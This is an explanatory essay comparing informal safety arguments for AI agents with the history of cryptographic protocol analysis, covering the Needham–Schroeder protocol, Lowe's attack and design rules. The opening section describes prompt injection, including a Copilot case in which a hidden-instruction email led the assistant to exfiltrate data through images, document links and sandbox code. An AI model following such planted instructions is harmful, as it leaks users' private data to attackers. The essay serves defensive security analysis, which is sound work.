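# How Far to Trust Informal Safety Arguments for AI Agents: Lessons from Security Protocols

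## Agents, protocols and kinds of security argument

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions for a user. People who build agents often defend a design with an informal safety argument, meaning a few plain sentences or a diagram with no precise model of the system behind them. For years, designers of cryptographic protocols, the message exchanges that let computers prove who they are and agree on secret keys, did much the same. Experts judged many of those protocols secure, sometimes with a supporting proof, and other experts later broke them. That record is evidence about how far agent builders should trust informal arguments.

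Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads their email and answers questions about it. The assistant has no tool for sending mail, and its builder says it is safe because it cannot send anything out.

That sentence is true only if several conditions hold. "Send" has to cover every route by which data can leave, not just outgoing mail. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) calls the possible routes "almost limitless", since any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or offers the user a link to click can carry data away. The programs around the assistant must not send data on its behalf. Ordinary software has to enforce the restriction, because a model that is only instructed not to send data may still do so. Data theft has to be the only harm that matters, since an assistant that cannot send anything can still give its user a false answer. All of these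 conditions must also still hold after the builder adds new features.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads its users' mail and documents, had failures of this kind in 2026. On December 3, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three ways to steal data from it without a click by the victim. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, the attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions. When the recipient, who had never opened the email, next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot pulled the email into its input and followed the instructions. Data could then leave in a request for an image, through a link in a document that Copilot had saved, or from code running in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to have no network access. The sandbox is the closest match to the email assistant, because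 its safety rested on the same claim that nothing could get out. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November, and the discoverers know of no affected customers. The same team had disclosed a similar Copilot flaw in June 2025. Each ability Copilot had gained over time (showing images, writing files, running code) had opened another way for data to leave.

### How an outsider comes to give an agent orders

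An agent works in a loop. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use a cooking assistant to illustrate it. A user asks for a healthy dinner recipe and the ingredients to make it. The agent searches for recipes, asks which one the user prefers, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. At each step the model takes in everything so far and produces the next action, which they write as

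*a* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *T*, *M* )

where *f* is the model, *p* the user's request, *T* the record of past actions and their results, and *M* whatever the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The sign ~ means that the model samples its action, so the same input can lead to different actions on different days. For security, the part that matters is to the right of the bar. A stranger's recipe blog, once the agent has read it, sits in *T*, in the same input as the user's own request.

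Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the content an agent reads, which the model follows as if its user had given the instruction. A common aim is exfiltration, which means sending private data out of a system to an attacker. Criminals have started to try prompt injection. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

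Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can stop this by marking the text as data, which the database will never run. In a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no comparable safeguard. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from the text before it, and nothing inside it keeps instructions and data apart. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully cure prompt injection, and calls models "inherently confusable".

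Developers label the input to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool. These labels have some effect, but it is uneven. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking more by how the text sounds than by its label. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, gave eight models contradictory instructions from the developer and the user on harmless matters such as output format. The models followed the developer in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. When nothing contradicted the developer's instruction, all eight followed it at least 94% of the time, so they were able to do what the developer asked. The results show that the influence of labels varies widely between models, but the percentages are not attack rates, because the experiment involved no hostile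 emails.

An agent should not ignore every instruction it finds in content, because some are legitimate. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a request to delete a certain file is routine if it serves a clean-up the user asked for, but an attack if a stranger planted it. The words are identical in both cases, so a filter that checks only the wording must either block legitimate work or let attacks through. Vendors often advertise that such filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker who can rephrase and try again needs only one success. David C advises builders to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the agent can do. "It cannot send anything out" is a claim about such a limit, so it is a better argument than "the model knows not to", though it still needs checking.

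### Protocols and "Satan's computer"

A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages between parties, meant to achieve a goal such as proving identity or agreeing on a key. Paulson, in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, starts with electronic car keys. Early key fobs transmitted a secret code, and a thief could record the signal and play it back. A better design takes three messages:

1. Fob to car: a request to unlock, with the car's identifier.
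2. Car to fob: a random number *N*, encrypted under a key *K* that the two share, written {*N*}*K*.
3. Fob to car: *N*.

The number *N* is a nonce, a value meant to be used only once. It shows that the reply is fresh, because a reply recorded yesterday won't match the new number the car generates today.

The manufacturer can put the same key in the fob and the car, but two strangers on the internet have no shared key to start with, so they use public-key cryptography. Each party has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, and only the holder of the private key can read it. The private key can also produce a digital signature that anyone can check with the public key. Public-key encryption is slow, so protocols mostly use it to deliver a new shared key, which then encrypts most of the data.

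If the fob and the car were the only parties, anyone could check those three messages by reading them through. But an attacker can copy, hold back and redirect messages, start its own exchanges, and feed pieces of one exchange into another, so the person judging the protocol has to consider every combination an attacker could assemble. The key fob exchange proves that something holding *K* has answered a new challenge, but not that the fob is near the car. Two thieves who relay the radio signals between a car in the drive and a fob in the hallway can complete the exchange without breaking any encryption.

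In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham explain why a protocol of only two to five messages can be hard to get right. It runs on a network controlled by an attacker, which amounts to a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by accident. Testing works tolerably well on Murphy's computer because accidents turn up at some rate. A malicious fault can stay hidden through any number of tests and appear when somebody profits from it. Researchers took twelve years to notice a disastrous flaw in a protocol published by Denning and Sacco, and seventeen to notice one in a three-message protocol by Needham and Michael Schroeder.

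### Threat models

A claim that a system is secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do, what is protected and what is assumed to work. Siu and colleagues' threat model covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, followed by assumptions about the system. For the email assistant, a builder might write that the attacker wants the contents of the mailbox, knows which product the company uses, can send the assistant any email and cannot log in as a member of staff, and that the mail server works as designed. A reviewer can then take the claim "it cannot send anything out" and check whether an attacker with those capabilities has any way to get data out. The reviewer can also spot omissions, such as the builder's failure to say what happens when the assistant's answer contains a link.

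Protocol researchers settled on a standard attacker, which they call the Dolev–Yao attacker after the two computer scientists who described it in 1983. It belongs to the symbolic model, in which cryptography is perfect and messages are expressions, much as in algebra. The attacker sees everything on the network and can block, replay or redirect any of it. It adds to what it knows by a handful of rules:

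- from a message made of two parts, it obtains each part, and it can join any two things it knows;
- from {*M*}*K* and the key that opens it, it obtains *M*;
- from *M* and *K*, it builds {*M*}*K*.

The attacker can do nothing else, so it cannot guess a nonce or a key, and it learns nothing from a ciphertext it cannot decrypt. Within those limits it can take as many steps as it likes, and it may also be a dishonest insider, a registered participant with its own keys. A protocol is secure in this model if no sequence of steps, however long, lets the attacker learn the secret or impersonate someone else. Proofs cover only what must never happen. Nobody can prove that a protocol ever finishes, as Paulson points out, because the attacker can always delete the messages.

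Assuming perfect cryptography is less reckless than it sounds. Anderson and Needham report that real attackers rarely attack the encryption algorithm itself, and that in banking and electricity metering the great majority of failures came from blunders in design and management.

### Four grades of argument

Arguments that a design is secure fall into roughly four grades, which differ mainly in how much of the reasoning is written down.

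The quickest kind of security argument is a rule of thumb, which condenses past failures into a check that takes a few minutes. The designer looks for a feature that has caused trouble before, or for a precaution that has prevented it. The designer assumes that the next attack will resemble earlier ones, and that it is obvious whether the design has the feature. Anderson and Needham claimed only that their own rules were useful, not that they were "necessary or sufficient". A protocol can follow all of them and still be broken by a new kind of attack.

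An informal argument explains why attacks on one particular design fail, based on how that design works. The email builder's sentence is an example. Its author checks the attacks that come to mind, and assumes that no others exist and that words such as "send" are clear. Even a correct argument can overlook an attack, as a fraud described by Anderson and Needham shows. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to work while its mainframes were busy overnight, so it stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip. An argument that no thief could read the PIN would have been correct. But nothing tied the PIN to the account, so a criminal with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and took the other customer's money.

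In a proof by hand, the author has to state assumptions and a goal, then derive the goal from the assumptions. Burrows, Abadi and Needham devised BAN logic for this in 1989. Under one of its rules, if Alice believes that she and Bob share a key, and she sees a message encrypted under that key, she may conclude that Bob once said it. If she also believes that the message is fresh, she may conclude that Bob believes it now. The analyst chains such steps until they reach the goal or get stuck, and getting stuck often points to a flaw. Other hand proofs aim to show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a hard mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers. Either kind of proof, if it contains no mistakes, shows that the goal follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe the real system. In Anderson and Needham's experience, most of the work was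 translating the protocol into BAN logic's notation, after which any bug was usually obvious. They suspected that the logic helped as much by forcing people to think clearly as by its mathematics.

Software can do the checking. A proof assistant verifies every step of a proof, and a model checker searches all the states that a model of limited size can reach, looking for a bad one. Both are forms of formal verification, and they remove slips and forgotten cases inside the model. The user still has to assume that the model matches the system, that the stated property is the one that matters, that the tool is correct and, for a search, that no attack needs a larger model. The first assumption failed when Paulson verified a protocol that let a group of any size authenticate one another. To escape American export controls, the actual design replaced encryption with exclusive-or, a simple bitwise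 operation. Paulson had no means of reasoning about exclusive-or, so he verified a version with encryption. In the exclusive-or version, any participant who cheated could obtain every session key handed out in that run. Formal tools have also produced false attacks. Paulson recalls published ones that put two nonces into a field with room for one.

Each higher grade makes it easier for an outside reader to find out exactly what the author assumed, and therefore where to look for a mistake. The grades do not rank arguments by truth, because a careful informal argument about the real system can be worth more than a machine-checked proof about the wrong system.

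### Warning and assurance

The same rule can be used to warn that a design is dangerous or to assure people that a design is safe. The email builder has probably heard the sensible warning that an agent is in danger if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out (Willison's "lethal trifecta"), and has concluded that an agent lacking one of the three is safe. That does not follow. The warning needs only to be right about agents that have all three properties, and a few real thefts are good evidence for it. The assurance is a claim about every attack on every agent that lacks one of them, including attacks nobody has thought of, and no number of thefts from agents with all three can support it. A mistaken assurance is also more harmful, because users can lose their data having had no reason to be on their guard, whereas a mistaken warning only leads the builder to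 give up a useful feature.

The history of security protocols is relevant to agents because protocol designers also defended small designs against opponents who choose the inputs, used arguments of all four grades, and then had decades to see which arguments held. The analogy has to be tested case by case, because honest parties in a protocol follow fixed steps that an analyst can write down in full, while nobody can yet specify in advance how a language model will respond to an email.

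## The Needham–Schroeder protocol: a flaw found after seventeen years

*Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers* (Needham and Schroeder, 1978) described several protocols that let two parties confirm each other's identity over a network controlled by an attacker. One uses public-key encryption, and its core is only three messages long. Seventeen years later, and six years after a proof supporting the protocol was published, Gavin Lowe of Oxford University showed how one user could pose as another. Researchers have since disagreed about whether Lowe broke the protocol.

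The full protocol has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. Suppose Alice already has Bob's public key, *Kb*, and Bob has Alice's, *Ka*. Alice chooses a nonce *Na*, and Bob chooses a nonce *Nb*. *A* stands for Alice's name.

1. Alice to Bob: {*Na*, *A*}*Kb*
2. Bob to Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*}*Ka*
3. Alice to Bob: {*Nb*}*Kb*

Alice sends Bob a new random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob sends her number back with one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then returns Bob's number.

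The case for the protocol is short. When Alice gets *Na* back, she reasons that only Bob could have decrypted message 1, so the reply must come from him. When Bob gets *Nb* back, he reasons that only Alice could have decrypted message 2, so message 3 must come from her. Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, makes explicit that Alice also assumes Bob has no reason to reveal *Na* to anyone else.

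Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that such protocols are "prone to extremely subtle errors" that normal operation is unlikely to expose, and they asked other researchers to develop ways to verify the protocols.

### The proof in BAN logic

Needham later helped to develop one himself. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out BAN logic and applied it to this protocol among others. Before using the logic's rules, the analyst rewrites each message as a statement and lists what the parties believe at the start. For this protocol the rule that does most of the work concerns shared secrets:

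If *P* believes that *Y* is a secret between *P* and *Q*, and *P* receives a statement *X* accompanied by *Y*, then *P* may believe that *Q* once said *X*.

For Bob, the proof assumes he believes that *Nb* is new and is a secret between himself and Alice. When message 3 arrives containing *Nb*, the rule lets him attribute the message to Alice. Because *Nb* is new, she must have sent the message recently, so he can also conclude that she still believes what it states.

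But message 3 contains only a number, so it is not obvious what Alice has stated. In their rewritten version, Burrows and colleagues added to the message the statement that *Na* is a secret between Alice and Bob, reasoning that Alice would not have sent the message unless she believed this. The proof concludes that Bob believes Alice regards *Na* as their shared secret, and that Alice believes Bob regards *Nb* in the same way.

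The analysis did reveal one weakness. To complete the proof, Burrows and colleagues had to assume each party knows that the public key it receives from the server is current. Nothing in the protocol guarantees this, so an attacker could replay an old message from the server containing a key that is no longer safe. Burrows and colleagues suggested adding timestamps.

BAN logic could not have found the other weakness. Meadows attributes this to its assumption that participants do not divulge secrets, which makes it miss an attack in which one of them does. Burrows and colleagues had said in their introduction that the logic did not cover untrustworthy participants or the "unauthorized release of secrets". In *The Descent of BAN*, Paulson calls the assumption about secrets defensible, because analysts already had other ways of looking for leaks. He also points out that BAN logic ignored unencrypted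 data, so an analyst could use it to "verify" a protocol that broadcast its secret key to everyone. Paulson reports that Needham himself came to call the logic obsolete. *Logic and Over-Simplification* (Needham, 1998) looks back at the simplifications that went into the logic.

### Lowe's attack

The attack that Lowe (1995) published requires a dishonest participant, Charlie, who is a legitimate user of the network with his own public key, *Kc*. While Alice is contacting Charlie for some ordinary reason, he opens a second session with Bob and pretends to be Alice.

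1. Alice to Charlie: {*Na*, *A*}*Kc*. Alice starts a normal session, and Charlie learns *Na*.
2. Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob: {*Na*, *A*}*Kb*. Charlie encrypts the same contents again, this time with Bob's public key.
3. Bob to Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*}*Ka*. Charlie intercepts this reply, but he cannot read it.
4. Charlie to Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*}*Ka*. Charlie forwards Bob's reply unchanged, as if it were his own. It has exactly the form that Alice expects from him.
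5. Alice to Charlie: {*Nb*}*Kc*. Alice decrypts the message, finds *Na* in it, and returns the other number to Charlie, who can now read it.
6. Charlie, posing as Alice, to Bob: {*Nb*}*Kb*.

Bob now believes that Alice has opened a session with him. He is right that she is online, since only she could have decrypted *Nb*, but she has never tried to contact him. Charlie got Alice to decrypt a message for him by making it look like part of her conversation with him, so he did not have to break any encryption.

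In this run, Alice sends her last message believing that *Na* is a secret between herself and Charlie. Burrows and colleagues had added to that message the statement that *Na* is a secret between Alice and Bob. That statement is therefore false, and Alice never believed it. Bob's starting belief about *Nb* also becomes false once Alice has answered Charlie. Lowe later described the BAN proof as incorrect. None of its steps is wrong, but the problem lies in what Burrows and colleagues assumed about the participants and in the meaning they gave to a message that contained only a number.

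How much harm Charlie can do depends on how Alice and Bob protect the rest of their conversation. Needham and Schroeder suggested either signing every message or numbering the messages starting from the secret nonces, so that an outsider could not guess the next number. If Bob insists on signatures, Charlie cannot send him anything more in Alice's name, although Bob still wrongly believes that she has started a session. If Bob relies on the nonces, Charlie can keep posing as Alice because he knows both of them. Steven Bellovin's blog post *Cryptography is Hard* (2015) describes a version in which the parties also compute their encryption key from the nonces. If Bob is Alice's mail server, the attacker can then read all her email.

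The repair is to put Bob's name, *B*, into message 2:

2. Bob to Alice: {*Na*, *Nb*, *B*}*Ka*

When Charlie forwards this message, Alice finds Bob's name where she expected Charlie's, and she stops. Charlie cannot change the name because it is encrypted and he cannot decrypt it.

Abadi and Needham (1994), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, had recommended this precaution of naming the parties in messages a year before Lowe's attack. Needham and Schroeder had explained the danger in 1978, a few pages before the public-key protocol. In a related protocol based on shared keys, Alice asks a server for a key to use with Bob, and they noted that the server's reply has to include Bob's name. Otherwise an intruder could change the name in her request to *X*, and she would talk to *X* without knowing it. In both protocols they put names into the server's replies, but they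 left Bob's name out of his own reply to Alice.

### How a model checker finds the attack

Lowe's 1996 paper, *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, showed how a model checker called FDR could find the attack. FDR takes a description of a system and a description of the behaviour its designer allows. It then checks whether the system can produce any sequence of events that is not allowed, and if so, displays that sequence.

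Lowe's system consisted of Alice, who could start one run of the protocol with one nonce; Bob, who could answer one run with one nonce; and an intruder with essentially the powers of the Dolev–Yao attacker. Lowe let FDR try every combination of those powers. He also assumed that the intruder was a registered user, so Alice might choose to open a session with it. FDR could not have found the attack without that assumption, which Lowe made before running any software.

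He then stated what the protocol should achieve, as two properties:

- Alice completes a session with Bob only if Bob has taken part in a run with Alice.
- Bob completes a session with Alice only if Alice has started a run with Bob.

FDR confirmed the property that protects Alice, but it found a sequence of eight events that violates the one that protects Bob. This sequence amounts to the attack above. Bob's reasoning was therefore unsound, although it reads almost identically to Alice's sound reasoning.

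*Na* and *Nb* differ because, in the original protocol, only message 1 contains a name. That name is Alice's, so Bob encrypts his reply for her, and *Na* goes to nobody else. With no name in message 2, Alice returns *Nb* to whoever she thinks she is talking to, which may be Charlie. The informal argument established who could open each message, but it did not cover where that person would then send the contents.

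FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol. Each of its two checks covered 251 states and took about thirty seconds, according to figures that Lowe gave Meadows. But FDR had checked only a system with one Alice and one Bob, each limited to a single run. It could have missed an attack that needs several runs, additional honest users, or one user who both starts and answers sessions.

Lowe proved by hand that if an attack existed on a system of any size, one would also exist on the small system. For Bob's side of the repaired protocol, the argument starts roughly by supposing that Charlie, posing as Alice, gets Bob to complete a session.

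1. Charlie must have obtained *Nb*, which Bob sent out only inside {*Na*, *Nb*, *B*}*Ka*.
2. Charlie cannot decrypt that message, so he must have replayed it to someone who can, and only Alice can.
3. Alice responds to such a message only as the second message of a run that she started. Since it contains Bob's name, she must have started that run with Bob.
4. Alice has therefore started a run with Bob, so what Bob believes is true and there has been no attack.

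Without Bob's name in the message, step 3 fails, because Alice might have started the run with anyone.

Lowe listed the assumptions behind this proof too. Step 3 needs the protocol's three messages to look different from one another, so that nobody can pass off one kind as another. Nonces must be new, private keys must stay private, and the attacker must be unable to alter an encrypted message without decrypting it. Lowe warned that this last condition can fail with cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages in blocks, because an attacker may be able to cut an encrypted message into usable pieces. His proof does not apply in that case. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008), in *Justifying a Dolev-Yao Model under Active Attacks*, later proved the repaired protocol secure without assuming perfect encryption.

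### Names mistaken for nonces

Meadows analysed the same protocol with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a tool developed at the US Naval Research Laboratory specifically for cryptographic protocols. The Analyzer works backwards from a bad outcome that the user describes, such as Bob accepting a session that Alice never started. It finds every situation that could have come immediately before that outcome, then every situation that could have come before those. Like later tools such as ProVerif and Tamarin, it can handle an unlimited number of runs. The user must first prove that whole families of situations can never arise, because otherwise the search may not end.

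The Analyzer reproduced Lowe's attack and found several more, one of which requires no dishonest participant. An outsider chooses a number *Ni* and sends it to Bob in Alice's name, which anyone can do because Bob's encryption key is public. Bob replies with {*Ni*, *Nb*}*Ka*. The outsider intercepts the reply and sends it to Alice as if it were the first message of a new session.

A first message should contain a nonce and a name, so Alice takes *Nb* to be the name of the person contacting her. To answer, she needs that person's public key, so she sends the server an unencrypted request for the key belonging to "*Nb*". The outsider reads *Nb* from the request and uses it to complete the session with Bob.

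Lowe's model did not contain this attack because he had left out the exchanges with the key server and assumed that nobody could mistake a nonce for a name. Meadows included the server and did not assume that Alice could tell a nonce from a name. She stressed that the difference came from these choices and did not necessarily reflect a limitation of FDR.

Under Meadows's assumptions, even the property that FDR had confirmed can fail, though only in the odd case where Alice opens a session with herself. Her first message is then {*Na*, *A*}*Ka*. An intruder can send it back to her as the reply, and she will accept her own name as the other party's nonce.

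Opinions differ on how seriously to take attacks of this kind. Paulson gives little weight to those in which a value would not fit its field. The 1978 paper offers some support for this view where names are concerned. Needham and Schroeder expected that, in a network with several servers, a full name would consist of a naming authority followed by a simple name, and a random number would rarely look like that. But they described their protocols as examples, not finished designs, and did not specify how a program should tell a name from a nonce. The attack's success would have depended on whether each programmer had written a check for this. Meadows claimed only that such attacks show where unambiguous formatting is vital, which seems right.

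Lowe's repair also stops these attacks, as a side effect. The original messages 1 and 2 each contained two items. In the repaired protocol the three messages contain two, three and one items, so a participant who can count the items cannot mistake one message for another. Meadows had the Analyzer search the repaired protocol exhaustively, still without assuming that anyone could tell a name from a nonce, and it found no attack. The longer of the two searches took a little under an hour. She regarded the result as independent confirmation of Lowe's proof, which was useful because people who check protocols by hand can easily see what they expect to see.

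### Was the protocol ever broken?

Paulson, who knew Needham, recalls that Needham and other senior researchers were "jolly annoyed" by Lowe's result. They objected that the attack works only if Alice opens a session with a criminal, whereas the protocol was meant to protect honest users from outsiders. On that view, the protocol did what its designers intended, and Lowe judged it by a standard that became common only later.

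Needham gave a similar account in a 1999 talk, *Keynote Address* (Needham, 2000). He recalled that he and Schroeder had been "quite explicit" in assuming that people were honest and programs were correct, while everything around them was "thoroughly wicked". Canetti, Meadows and Syverson, in *Environmental Requirements for Authentication Protocols*, accept that the 1978 design assumed trusted partners. They add that the attacker model was still evolving at the time, and that people now sometimes wrongly suppose that Needham and Schroeder tried and failed to meet the later standard. Anderson and Bond say that the inventors of the shared-key protocol, which appeared in the same 1978 paper, claimed only that it protected honest insiders from dishonest outsiders.

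The 1978 paper is less explicit than Needham remembered. It states what an intruder can do to messages on the network, but never that users are honest. Paulson relies on a sentence in which Needham and Schroeder offer their service to parties that "choose to communicate securely". In the next sentence they say they have left out how to force everyone to communicate securely and how to stop particular users from communicating. They were distinguishing voluntary from compulsory security and did not address whether users were honest.

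Other passages suggest that Needham and Schroeder did consider dishonest users. They worried that Alice might be given "the public key of some miscreant". They also designed digital signatures so that a sender could not credibly disown a message and a recipient could not alter one undetected. But Alice does not deliberately open a session with the dishonest party in any of these passages. The most likely explanation is that they assumed partners would be honest when they designed this exchange, and did not write the assumption down.

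By 1989 the assumption was in print, in the introduction to the BAN paper, but Burrows, Abadi and Needham did not keep to it. Immediately after their proof of the Needham–Schroeder protocol, they described an attack on a protocol in X.509, a draft international standard. An intruder replays an old message from Alice to Bob, who answers with a new nonce. The intruder then gets Alice to open a session with him, passes Bob's nonce to her as his own, and uses her signed reply to convince Bob that the old message is recent. They treated this as a real flaw and suggested adding Bob's name to the last message. Like Lowe's attack, this one depends on Alice opening a session with the attacker, and the remedy is the same, though it also exploits an unchecked timestamp. It is hard to argue that such attacks were out of scope when Needham and his colleagues had reported one in someone else's protocol.

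If the objection is nevertheless right, the protocol met its designers' goal and the short argument for it was correct, but only for a network on which everyone Alice contacts is honest. The 1978 paper did not state that condition, and a company that adopted the protocol could hardly have checked it on a large network. Bellovin points out that Charlie himself need not be a criminal, because an attacker who has broken into his computer can carry out the same attack. Alice therefore has to trust the security of every computer she contacts as well as the honesty of its owner.

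If the objection is right, the protocol also became unsafe without anyone changing it, because people began to use networks where they could not vouch for everyone they contacted. Canetti and colleagues expect threat models to keep changing. The standard model of 2002 allowed for the theft of old session keys, the temporary keys that protect a single conversation, but usually not for the theft of a key still in use. Canetti and colleagues describe an early web-security protocol for which the theft of a key in use was a realistic danger.

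## Rules of thumb for designing protocols

Needham and Schroeder had asked for methods of verifying protocols, and formal analysis was one answer. Needham also worked on another, writing down rules to keep designers from making common mistakes. In protocol design, these rules are the closest precedent for short safety rules about agents, such as the lethal trifecta.

Abadi and Needham presented their principles in 1994 and expanded the paper in 1996. They had noticed that hard-to-analyse protocols tend to share certain features, which they advised designers to avoid. They thought formal methods could find mistakes but gave designers little direct help.

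Two of the eleven principles are general. One is that "every message should say what it means", so that a reader could write out its content as a plain English sentence without knowing the context. The other is that the designer should state the conditions for acting on a message clearly enough for a reviewer to judge them. The remaining nine are more specific. For example, one is that recent use of a key does not make the key new, and another is that a recipient should be able to tell which step of which protocol a message belongs to. Meadows's trick of passing off a nonce as a name works only where a designer has neglected this last principle.

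### "Neither necessary nor sufficient"

Abadi and Needham wrote in their abstract that the principles are "neither necessary nor sufficient for correctness".

These rules are not necessary, because a protocol can break one and still work. In a protocol by Otway and Rees, Alice and Bob each share a key with a server, which issues them a new key, *Kab*, for talking to each other. The server's reply to Alice is {*Na*, *Kab*}*Kas*, where *Na* is her nonce and *Kas* is the key she shares with the server. The reply does not mention Bob, although Alice needs to know that the new key is for talking to him. It works because Alice had earlier sent the server *Na* encrypted together with both names, so to her *Na* stands for the pair. Bob's nonce identifies the pair to him in the same way.

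This is a fragile way to build a protocol, as Abadi and Needham knew from experience. In their 1989 paper with Burrows, they had suggested in passing that Bob did not need to encrypt his nonce. Mao and Boyd later explained that he did, because the encryption ties the nonce to the names. Abadi and Needham admitted the error and blamed it partly on inexperience. They recommended putting both names in the server's replies, which would let Alice and Bob safely send their nonces unencrypted.

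Following the principles is not sufficient for security, because none of them forbids a protocol from broadcasting its own keys. Abadi and Needham thought such a rule too obvious to list. If a server announced, unencrypted, "*K* is a new key for Alice to use with Bob", the message would say exactly what it meant, but everyone on the network would have the key.

### Two protocols with a missing name

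The third principle is that a message should name any party whose identity is essential to its meaning. Abadi and Needham wrote that this rule is "obvious and simple, yet it is commonly ignored".

Their first example is the protocol that Denning and Sacco published in 1981, in a paper that also proposed timestamps to fix a weakness in Needham and Schroeder's shared-key protocol. Alice fetches certificates for her own and Bob's public keys, then sends Bob a new key *Kab* and the time *Ta*. Writing sig*A*( … ) for data that Alice has signed, the important part of her message is:

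Alice to Bob: {sig*A*(*Kab*, *Ta*)}*Kb*

The encryption keeps *Kab* from everyone except Bob, and the signature shows that it came from Alice. Nothing in the signed part shows whom she meant it for, so a dishonest Bob can reuse it:

1. Bob decrypts Alice's message and keeps the signed contents.
2. Bob, posing as Alice, to Carol: {sig*A*(*Kab*, *Ta*)}*Kc*

Until the timestamp expires, Carol believes that she shares *Kab* with Alice, and Bob can read whatever she encrypts with it. Alice can prevent this by signing (*A*, *B*, *Kab*, *Ta*), because Carol would then find Bob's name where her own should be.

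As in Lowe's attack, Alice contacts someone dishonest, who then poses as her to a third person. Abadi and Needham called this attack's consequences "dramatic". They noted that designers usually assume that both parties are honest, and asked anyone who relied on that assumption to state it.

The other example comes from an early version of SSL, which the browser company Netscape designed to secure web connections. Alice's browser proves her identity to Bob's web server like this, with *CA* standing for her certificate:

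1. Alice to Bob: {*Kab*}*Kb*
2. Bob to Alice: {*Nb*}*Kab*
3. Alice to Bob: {*CA*, sig*A*(*Nb*)}*Kab*

Abadi and Needham left the attack as an exercise. In one solution, Bob opens his own connection to Carol's server, collects her challenge, and gives it to Alice as if it were his. Alice signs it, and Bob passes the signature to Carol, who takes him for Alice. If Alice instead signs (*A*, *B*, *Kab*, *Nb*), Carol sees the wrong name and key.

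SSL is better evidence for the naming rule than the Denning–Sacco protocol is. The principles first appeared some months before Netscape's draft of October 31, 1994, so nobody could have fitted the rule to the draft's flaw. Netscape corrected that flaw, along with others that Abadi and Needham had found.

Omitting a name can also let someone impersonate a user who is offline. In a protocol by Woo and Lam, Bob sends Alice a nonce, she encrypts it with a key she shares with a server, and Bob asks the server to check her answer. The server's reply contains only the nonce. Charlie, a registered user, can ask to log in twice, once as himself and once as Alice. He encrypts Alice's nonce with his own key and submits the result under his own name. Bob forwards it to the server as Charlie's answer, and the server decrypts it and sends back the nonce. Bob recognises the nonce as Alice's and accepts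 her login. If the reply had also named the person whose answer the server checked, Bob would have seen Charlie's name instead of Alice's.

### Testing the naming rule on Needham–Schroeder

The second message of the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol is {*Na*, *Nb*}*Ka*, which means roughly "Bob has received *Na* and sends Alice *Nb* in return". Bob's identity is essential to that meaning, but the message doesn't include his name. Lowe's repair adds it. Applying a one-sentence rule from 1994 therefore reveals, without a model checker, a flaw that the BAN proof of 1989 missed.

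Abadi and Needham do not seem to have noticed. Both versions of their paper examine the shared-key protocol from 1978, but neither mentions the public-key one. In 1995 Needham wrote a second set of rules with Ross Anderson, specifically for public-key protocols, and left his own public-key protocol out of that paper too. Nothing in these papers suggests that he applied the rule he helped to write to his own protocol.

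Applying the rule looks easy now because Lowe has shown where to look. In 1994 a reviewer would have had to deal with an exception, since Abadi and Needham allowed a designer to leave out a name that the recipient can deduce from other data or the keys in use. Alice seems able to deduce Bob's name from *Na*, according to the informal argument for the protocol, but a dishonest recipient can pass *Na* on. The reviewer would have had to find something close to Lowe's attack to see that the exception does not apply.

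The rule also gives a false positive. The third message, {*Nb*}*Kb*, contains no names, although it is supposed to convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Adding names there would not have stopped Lowe's attack, because Charlie can decrypt Alice's version of that message and write a new one for Bob with any names he likes. Lowe's repaired protocol still has no names in its third message, and he proved it secure under his assumptions. The naming rule would have given a reviewer a useful short list of places to examine, but the reviewer would still have had to work out which of them mattered.

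### Oracles, other people's secrets and explicitness

The second set of rules is the eight in Anderson and Needham's *Robustness principles for public key protocols*. One of them is never to become an "oracle" for an opponent, meaning someone the opponent can induce to sign or decrypt things for them.

Simmons found an example in a protocol by Tatebayashi, Matsuzaki and Newman, in which a server does most of the arithmetic for two users with weak hardware, Alice and Bob. Everyone works modulo a large number *n* that only the server can factor, so only the server can extract cube roots. Alice chooses a random number *a*, and Bob chooses a random number *b*. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which cancels out when applied twice with the same value.

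1. Alice to server: *a*³ mod *n*
2. Bob to server: *b*³ mod *n*
3. Server to Alice: *a* ⊕ *b*

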